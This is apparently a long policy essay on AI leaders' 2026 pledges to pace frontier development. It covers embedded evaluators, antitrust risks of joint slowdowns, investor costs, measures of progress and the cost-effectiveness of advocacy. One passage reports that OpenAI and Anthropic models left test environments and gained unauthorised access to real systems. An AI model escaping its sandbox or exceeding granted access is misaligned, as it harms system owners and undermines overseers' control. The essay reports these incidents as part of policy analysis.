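| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower gains in capability, under a three-step plan | To give outside evaluators access to Anthropic, whatever rivals did | No halt to training; the delay should not exceed the American lead over China |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific | None stated |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The "need to pace the frontier" | Similar access for evaluators; no stock-market listing in 2026 | Progress would still be rapid |
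| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's essay | Nothing specific | The details "need working through" |

### What Amodei's plan would do

The first step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including offices, badges and laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. This would not slow development directly, but it would allow a company that promised to wait to prove that it was waiting.

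In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third step is a set of agreements with authoritarian governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to get, testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

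The limit concerning China makes the second step much weaker than it sounds. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he also writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In December, Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind, and Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months. A slowdown among American companies alone could therefore gain well under a year, unless China slowed too. Amodei's answer is partly to hold China back through three bills he supports, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

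Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that only an international agreement could provide that time. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Amodei's plan would not allow enough time if alignment takes ten years of careful work, but if it takes only two, a pause would give up AI's benefits for little gain.

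Altman's version is less demanding. He said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026)). On this account, a slowdown is a side effect of spending more on safety, so a company could meet that standard while improving its models faster than before.

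### What had happened by December

The promise about evaluators produced results quickly. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

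Amodei's six-week delay of Anthropic's next pretraining run is the clearest example of a leader slowing his own company after September. He did not make the delay conditional on other companies doing the same. The closest the companies came to a joint agreement was the voluntary accord at the White House, under which each company polices itself.

Companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. On December 1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The tests ran with the models' safeguards off and no one defending the network, but they still show a large gain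 in hacking ability, the kind that made Amodei worry about swarms of agents.

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, listing five things he thought any federal law should contain: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier AI development. He wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. This was stricter than the draft Anthropic had circulated in October, which would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz agreed with him about state laws and liability, but complained that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence to set an example it could also set from second place.

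Other people in the industry never agreed to slow down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the leading companies. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' concern that a slowdown would consolidate those companies' power just as many others were trying to catch up. This objection is strongest against a freeze that applies to everyone, since a limit on only the largest training runs would let smaller companies close the gap. But that would also create more frontier developers, all of whom would have to agree to the next slowdown.

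### Why a joint promise might be illegal

About a week after the leaders' statements, four people who subscribed to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). They claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could leave paying customers with worse products than competition would have (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

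American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering justifications for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. An agreement to delay better models fits this test poorly because its main benefit is safety, not competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was a danger.

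A company is still allowed to slow down on its own, even if it hopes rivals will copy it. The subscribers therefore have to show that the four companies made an agreement, and three short posts endorsing an essay are weak evidence of one. The companies' best defence may be that they kept releasing better models.

Antitrust law is thus strictest about joint promises, the kind that would help most in a coordination game. A company can still invite evaluators in, delay its own training run or lobby for a law that binds everyone, and it cannot blame antitrust law for failing to do so. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

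In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown should get special treatment. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. For example, the Justice Department could issue a business review letter saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should never trade off competition against other benefits. Another warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

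Guidance would remove only part of the antitrust risk. A business review letter describes the Justice Department's own intentions, so customers could still sue, and those who win can collect three times their losses. A company that wanted complete protection would need an act of Congress. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, October 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks without one. The suspicion is reasonable, because talks that let companies agree to wait for a safety test could also let them agree on prices. A law setting one limit for everyone would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

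### What investors lose by waiting

Anthropic went public on November 19, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Buyers at that price expect enormous future profits. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that before the sale, Anthropic had estimated that it could eventually compete for more than $30 trillion in revenue.

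The cost of a delay to shareholders depends heavily on whether rivals wait too. If investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year and a delay simply moves all of Anthropic's profits back, six weeks would cut a $1.75 trillion valuation by about $19 billion, or 1 percent, and a year would cut it by about $160 billion, or 9 percent. The loss could be far larger if customers left for OpenAI in the meantime. A joint slowdown might raise profits for a while, because companies could spend less on research without losing customers. Investors would then be easier to persuade, but the higher profits would also make the agreement harder to defend against an antitrust suit.

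Investors have not obviously punished Anthropic for caution so far. Its shares fell below their offer price within a week of the sale, but were about 45 percent above that price on December 4, four days after Amodei disclosed the training delay, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). Other news may have moved the price, and the delay was only six weeks. Still, it is a counterexample for chief executives who say that the market would never tolerate any delay.

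Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private spares him quarterly questions from public shareholders, but he still has to raise money from investors who can choose a faster-moving rival.

### Whether the pace fell

Nobody can yet say whether the September statements slowed AI. Release dates are the easiest measure to find, but they are one of the worst because training takes so long. A model released in November was probably well into training before September, and a training run postponed in the autumn may not affect a company's products until 2027. Companies also hold back finished models for reasons unrelated to research. On August 19, before any of the four leaders had endorsed Amodei's plan, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that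 the frontier looked "sort of paused", but several stronger models came out that autumn.

Capability scores are a better measure than release frequency because they track how much models improve, but they are still too noisy to detect a moderate change this soon. Epoch AI's figures imply progress of about two points a month on its index. At that rate, the index would rise about 5.5 points in the 12 weeks from September 12 to December 5. If the statements had cut the rate by a fifth, the rise would have been 4.4 points. The difference of about one point is smaller than the three-point gap between Google's best model and the joint leaders in October, and a single release could hide it.

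An index of the whole frontier can also mislead because it follows whichever company is ahead. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, that the frontier's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's did. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, after which the company caught up and took the lead. If one company slowed down and another overtook it, the index might hardly change.

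Google DeepMind's capability index avoids that problem by following a single laboratory. In October the company reported a steady rise, with no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). It attributed the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. The index provides evidence about whether AI was accelerating Google's research before the autumn, but little evidence about the effect of statements made a month before the report. Outsiders also have to trust Google's choice of tests.

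OpenAI's pretraining loss, which comes from an earlier stage of development, measures how badly a base model predicts text, in this case OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published its record of this loss on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Researchers can measure loss long before a product is ready, so continued measurements could reveal a change in pace sooner than releases would. But most of the acceleration came before September, and loss doesn't capture what a model gains from later training.

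These figures fit better than Google's with Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up this year. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, on November 29 called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. But nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's jump has a simpler cause, the large-scale training in reasoning that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier. If so, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is weaker than he thinks.

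The disagreement matters because Altman promised only that progress would be slower than it otherwise could be. If AI is accelerating its own development, models could improve faster in 2027 than in 2026 and the companies could still have kept their word. Checking whether they did would require internal records, such as when each training run was due to start, when it did start and how much compute went to making models more capable. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed than anyone outside to ask for these records.

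### What changed the leaders' minds

Three of the four men had moved towards a slowdown before Coxon resigned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said in early June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. Hassabis had said in January that he would probably support a pause if everyone joined, and in July he proposed a standards body to test frontier models. By late July Altman had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing, so the essay can't have caused that decision.

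Of the leaders, Musk changed his position most visibly. He had stayed out of the industry's previous calls for a slowdown that year, but an hour after a rival published his argument, Musk posted that he agreed. However, he had signed the 2023 pause letter and then announced his own AI company a few months later, so his endorsement doesn't reliably predict what he will do.

The summer's incidents probably did more to persuade the leaders than any campaign. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards (PBS). Altman's remarks about slowing down and the July staff statement came soon afterwards. Amodei cites the OpenAI breach as one of his two reasons, and the other is not Coxon's resignation. A chief executive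 might prefer to credit an incident rather than an employee who had just embarrassed him, but a detailed plan for embedded evaluators probably took more than four days to prepare.

Coxon's post may explain the timing of the leaders' decision better than the decision itself. The post had alarmed the public, the midterms were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. This gave leaders who already had doubts a reason to express them that week. Their staff had made it easier in July by showing that a senior person could ask for the tools to slow down without losing standing in the industry. These influences worked together, and four leaders are too few to tell how much each influence mattered.

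Amodei's second essay describes another way to influence leaders, through the people they want to hire. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. This approach might work for publishing safety tests or admitting evaluators. It would probably work less well for a long delay, since many talented researchers want to work on the newest model.

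### Are the leaders serious?

Sceptics think the leaders get a reputation for responsibility while leaving governments to do the difficult part. OpenAI wrote in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. That principle is sound, but it was also convenient for OpenAI when the US president opposed slowing down. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, argues that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

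Karpf also criticises the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them severely. METR can publish a damaging report about Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run. Publicity might be enough to influence a company that markets itself as careful, but it is much less likely to influence a competitor that doesn't.

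The best reply to the sceptics is that some leaders have made real sacrifices. Anthropic gave up six weeks of a lead of perhaps a few months, OpenAI postponed what could have been an enormous share sale, and both let in outsiders who can publish criticism. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait, and Anthropic needed time to protect its model from thieves. These actions therefore don't prove a selfless motive, but a company that cared only about its image could have published an essay and done nothing more.

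Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge, OpenAI has done less to slow itself since September, and Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific enough to check. A leader who wanted to convince the sceptics could name a capability level that his company will not train beyond until certain tests are complete, have METR confirm that it is waiting, and keep waiting after a rival releases something better. He could do the first two without an antitrust exemption or a new law. He would lose customers by doing the third, and none of the four has yet publicly committed to it.

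## Comparing the levers by cost and effect

Someone with $1 million to spend on slowing AI has to choose between efforts with very different products. A briefing team collects signatures, a staff programme holds conversations, and a media campaign collects views. To compare them, we can convert each into months of delay at the frontier:

expected delay = (chance of persuading the actor) × (chance that it then acts) × (chance that the action binds rivals) × (months gained) − (chance of backfire) × (months lost)

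The actor is whoever has to decide, such as Congress or a company's management. Persuading it means winning enough support for a slowdown to let it act, when it would otherwise have lacked that support.

### Which terms have data

Persuasion has the best data, but its success rate depends heavily on what the persuaded person has to do. About half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed signed its statement. In 2015, the political scientist Adam Zelizer tested a harder request, cosponsoring a bill, in an American state legislature. He randomly chose which legislators would hear research on bills about veterans, and he told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that talking to 20 of them won one cosponsor. That is a tenth of ControlAI's rate, even though the bills threatened no powerful industry. Camp and colleagues, including Zelizer, later tested professional lobbyists and found no effect.

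The chance that a persuaded actor will act is mostly a guess, since no country has passed a law to pause AI. It probably rises with time. In its review of the study of Washington lobbying by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, the think tank PPI noted that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years can't count on having that extra time.

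There is no good data on whether an action would constrain rivals. The months of delay are easier to estimate when a single company slows down, because we know roughly how far behind its competitors are, but for a law they are speculative. In a discussion of *Is Pausing AI Possible*, one sceptic guessed that a strictly enforced limit on compute would slow progress by a factor of two to four, and doubted that any policy could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years. If progress ran at half speed, each year of enforcement would add six months of delay, so a two-year delay would take four years.

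The risk of backfire is the hardest factor to estimate. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that earlier warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could likewise start an arms race. A co-author replied that Altman was already an entrepreneur and Amodei already an AI researcher, so both continued in their professions, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people. The reply may be right about governments, but the example still shows that someone can accept the warning and conclude that they should build AI.

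### Three ways to spend $1 million

Suppose that $1 million pays for five people for a year, or for advertising.

- **Briefing team.** At the rate ControlAI has managed in Washington, five people would meet about 100 members of Congress. That would produce about 48 signatures at the British rate, or five cosponsors at Zelizer's.
- **Staff outreach.** If each person held 200 long conversations with employees of AI companies, and they responded like the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022, about 150 would do something new at work as a result. Few of those actions would delay a training run.
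- **Media campaign.** At a typical YouTube price of $9 per thousand views, the money would show an advertisement ten times each to about 11 million people. ControlAI hopes that $16 million of advertising would help expand its mailing list from 180,000 to 2 million. If the advertising did all the work, $1 million would add about 114,000 people. About 2 percent of the list acts when asked, so the new subscribers would send some 2,300 messages per request, or four for each member of Congress.

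The advertising figures come from *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's plan for expansion, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour. None of these numbers measures how likely Congress or a company is to change course, so every input in the next table is invented.

| | Briefing team | Staff outreach | Media campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Congress | One company's management | Congress, through voters |
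| Chance of persuading it | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| Chance that it then acts | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that the action binds rivals | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Months gained | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| Backfire | 1% chance of losing 1 month | 1% chance of losing half a month | 2% chance of losing 1 month |
| Expected delay | 0.60 days | 0.15 days | 0.21 days |

The briefing team ranks first, but its 0.6 days is an average over very unequal outcomes. It has about one chance in 800 of producing a law that binds rivals for two years, and otherwise it gains nothing or does slight harm. A donor who makes a single grant will almost certainly see no benefit.

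The ranking is also fragile, as the next table shows. Each row makes one change to the original inputs.

| Expected delay in days | Briefing team | Staff outreach | Media campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| A law has a 10% chance of binding rivals, not 25% | 0.06 | 0.15 | −0.28 |
| A company's delay has a 50% chance of binding rivals, not 10% | 0.60 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
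| The media campaign is twice as likely to persuade | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| Actions that don't bind rivals still gain some time | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The chances multiply, so halving any one of them halves the gain. The most important assumption is therefore the one with the widest plausible range, which is the chance that a delay or a law binds rivals. Staff outreach ranks above briefings if a company's delay has more than a 25 percent chance of binding the others, which a conditional pledge across several companies might achieve. It also ranks higher if a law has less than a 12.5 percent chance of binding foreign rivals. The choice between briefings and a media campaign depends more on how well advertising persuades and how often it backfires.

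The last row corrects a flaw in the formula, which counts no benefit from slowing one company or country while others carry on. It assumes that an American law would still gain six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated for a pause by the United States alone, and that one company's delay would still gain half a month. Staff outreach then does as well as the media campaign. This correction matters most to anyone who thinks a treaty is unlikely, since most of the delay they can hope for would come from slowing only some companies or countries.

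### Why the efforts are worth more together

The estimates in the tables assume that each effort is the only one. But a legislator who understands the problem is more likely to act if voters care about it. Suppose a media campaign raised a briefed Congress's chance of acting from 10 to 15 percent. The delay expected from the briefing team's work would rise by 0.45 days, more than twice the delay expected from the media campaign alone. García Martínez saw a small effect of this kind in Britain, where emails from constituents made the issue more salient to MPs and helped her campaign to spread.

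Legislators can't study every bill, so they often copy colleagues they trust, according to LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019). A briefing that persuades a respected committee member may therefore have as much effect as several that persuade less influential legislators.

A worried company leader can do more to slow AI development when a law would also bind his rivals. On the assumptions above, a two-month delay at his company delays the field by half a month if competitors continue, and by two months if they have to wait too. Once such a law is in force, his worry matters less because he has to obey it anyway. His support is most useful while the bill is pending, when he can tell his lobbyists to stop fighting it.

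The efforts can also interfere with each other. Republicans would be harder to brief if a media campaign made slowing AI look like a Democratic cause. Members of a mass movement may also have other priorities. A PauseAI organiser estimated in *Existential AI Safety Needs an Effective Social Movement* that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. PauseAI keeps its message to politicians on extinction, but a larger movement would be harder to hold to one demand.

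### What a dollar of attention buys

The most detailed published estimates compare videos. In *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health charities. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share that people watched, which they assumed was a third where they had no data. They multiplied the result by scores for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much they wanted people to hear that message. They then divided by cost, including the market value of unpaid work.

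Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. YouTube advertising bought about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10. The gap is partly due to the scoring, since a minute with an audience score of 4 counts as four minutes. Even so, video makers seem to get attention more cheaply than advertisers do. Mox, which hosts a fellowship for such creators, promoted it in *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* by citing about 120 minutes per dollar.

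One of the ranked creators disputed the data. He said it understated his short videos' viewing time by a factor of ten and counted $24,000 of work instead of $8,000. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch stood by the $24,000 figure because it included weeks of unpaid work, but he accepted that some of the other data could be wrong. The ranking is not yet much of a guide for donors, since one dispute can change a score by a factor of about 20.

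The same creator objected more fundamentally in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. In May 2025, a small channel called Siliconversations published a video devoted to getting viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. A polished video by the channel Rational Animations and ControlAI got 1.4 million views but, he believes, led to far fewer emails, which would be less than one per 700 views.

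Emails don't by themselves slow AI development either. At the rate lgonza estimated for ControlAI's British supporters, the emails from the successful video would have led to one or two lawmakers' signatures. The video may also have influenced some viewers in ways that email counts don't measure. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos. That is a good result for safety research, but it slows AI only if their work leads someone to delay development.

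Outreach to researchers has also been measured in a unit that can't be converted into months of delay without several more guesses. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) valued a competition, a social event and a workshop in "quality-adjusted research years", a unit that a donor who wants more safety research can use.

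### A price for a worldwide ban

Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10 percent chance of an international ban on superintelligence within a few years, and $500 million a year about 30 percent. They say these figures are mostly gut feeling, though two of them guessed independently and got similar answers. One had started to assign a probability to each obstacle, but stopped because adding more obstacles can make the overall probability as low as one likes.

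Critics replied that nothing in the plan explained why the second figure was 30 percent and not 3 or 0.3. The six obstacles the plan lists can be used to check how optimistic the first figure is. ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, its cost estimates have to hold, and it has to keep raising money. The issue has to become one of the top ten in the United States and two or three other major countries, governments have to act on the right understanding of it, and the result has to be a ban that either includes China or can deter it. For all six to succeed one time in ten, each needs an average chance of about 68 percent, given success at the ones before, which seems high for the last three.

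The staffing plan is also optimistic. For 18 advocates to meet every member of Congress in three to six months, each would need to hold three to six times as many meetings as ControlAI's American staff have managed per person. ControlAI's estimate is more useful for showing diminishing returns. It implies that ten times the money would triple the chance of success, so the first $50 million would do far more per dollar than the next $450 million.

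### Three researchers for every advocate

Another way to compare the levers is to ask which kind of work has too few people. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), the American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver argued that AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate and that this is backwards. He looked up the staff of American organisations on their websites and LinkedIn, sorted them by job title, and found the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. He argued that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it does little good when there are few advocates to use it. By comparison, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024.

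He also answered several arguments for waiting. He said that requiring a chief executive to consult an insurer, an auditor or a regulator before deploying a billion-dollar model would clearly help, in reply to those who think the right policies are still too uncertain. He estimated that his group's stricter proposals would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year. He also said that ordinary politeness prevents most of the harm that people fear from clumsy advocacy.

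The count has weaknesses. He did not publish the list of names, he worked for an advocacy group that was struggling to raise money, and many researchers also talk to officials. The numbers are from 2025 and have probably changed. More importantly, the ratio doesn't by itself show whether the field has more need of another researcher or another advocate. Suppose the field's value is the quality of its ideas multiplied by the strength of its advocacy, and each grows in proportion to the number of people working on it. Splitting the same people evenly would then produce about 48 percent more value than the split he found, but reversing the ratio, to three advocates for every researcher, would produce no more value than before.

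His conclusion therefore also assumes that the field already has more good ideas than it can promote. That looks true for bills on testing and whistleblowers, but it is less true for treaties, because parts of verification remain unsolved. García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more resources but puts little weight on the exact ratio, which seems sounder.

### Lighter interventions

An advocate can seek something much smaller than a law by persuading a company to admit evaluators, an agency to issue guidance, or a minister to ask for earlier access to a model. These steps are cheap and quick. Anthropic had evaluators in place about a month after Amodei promised them, whereas Britain's Climate Change Act took more than three years from draft to law. If a light measure turns out to be a mistake, the people who agreed to it can drop it, which is an advantage while experts still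 disagree about the danger. A private request also gives the two political parties nothing to fight over.

Light measures are easy to drop, which is also their main weakness, as with Google's promise not to build AI weapons. Someone who agrees to a request because it requires no sacrifice has not shown that he would agree to one that requires a large sacrifice, and a voluntary step by one company puts no pressure on its rivals. Light measures do well on the first two terms of the formula and badly on the next two.

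They don't always avoid polarisation either. President Biden's executive order on AI, which needed no vote in Congress, required companies to report the results of safety tests. President Trump repealed it. A commenter on Mass_Driver's article argued that the order had turned a fairly neutral subject into one that Republicans opposed. Mass_Driver thought Republican opposition was weaker than the commenter claimed, but agreed that it had been careless to rely on one party. He advises advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

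Light measures make most sense as preparation for stronger ones. Evaluators who are already inside a company can later check whether it is obeying a law, and an official who has asked for early access once will know what to demand in an emergency. But if a company offers a light measure as a reason not to legislate, accepting it could lose more time than it gains.

### The ethics of targeted persuasion

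Trying to persuade a particular senator or engineer is not wrong in itself, since companies, charities and constituents all do it. But the person being persuaded usually knows less about the subject than the advocate, and often no one else is in the room to object.

At a minimum, advocates should not lie. García Martínez adds that lawmakers compare notes, so an advocate who changes her message to please one party will lose the trust of both. Her rule, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," still lets advocates choose their examples. An advocate can talk about military security to a member of the armed services committee and about jobs to a trade unionist, provided that she believes both arguments and would be happy for each to hear what she told the other. She would break the rule if she told one that the aim is modest regulation and the other that it is a ban.

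This rule is awkward for campaigners who want to prevent extinction but find that other messages work better. Someone who sincerely worries about both water use and extinction can campaign on both, but someone who cares only about extinction and recruits people by talking about water is using them for a purpose they haven't agreed to. Staying silent about the real concern also has a drawback. Mass_Driver points out that if experts kept quiet about a danger for years, people would later ask why.

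Honest advocates also share the evidence against their own side. If they say that leading scientists fear extinction, they should add, at least when asked, that many AI researchers think the risk is low. Targets can make this harder. Miotti and colleagues want measures so clear that a new graduate can be told to "make it go up", and they believe this stops staff from fooling themselves about progress. But a junior employee who has to raise the number of signatures has a reason to leave out anything that might make a lawmaker hesitate.

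Finally, people should know who is paying for advocacy. ControlAI has worked with 14 video makers and other creators, some of them paid, and viewers will reasonably judge a warning differently if they know its creator was paid. Disclosure matters at least as much when the money comes from AI companies or their executives, as it did on both sides of the midterms. Legislators who hear from a group funded this way should be able to find out which developer stands to gain.
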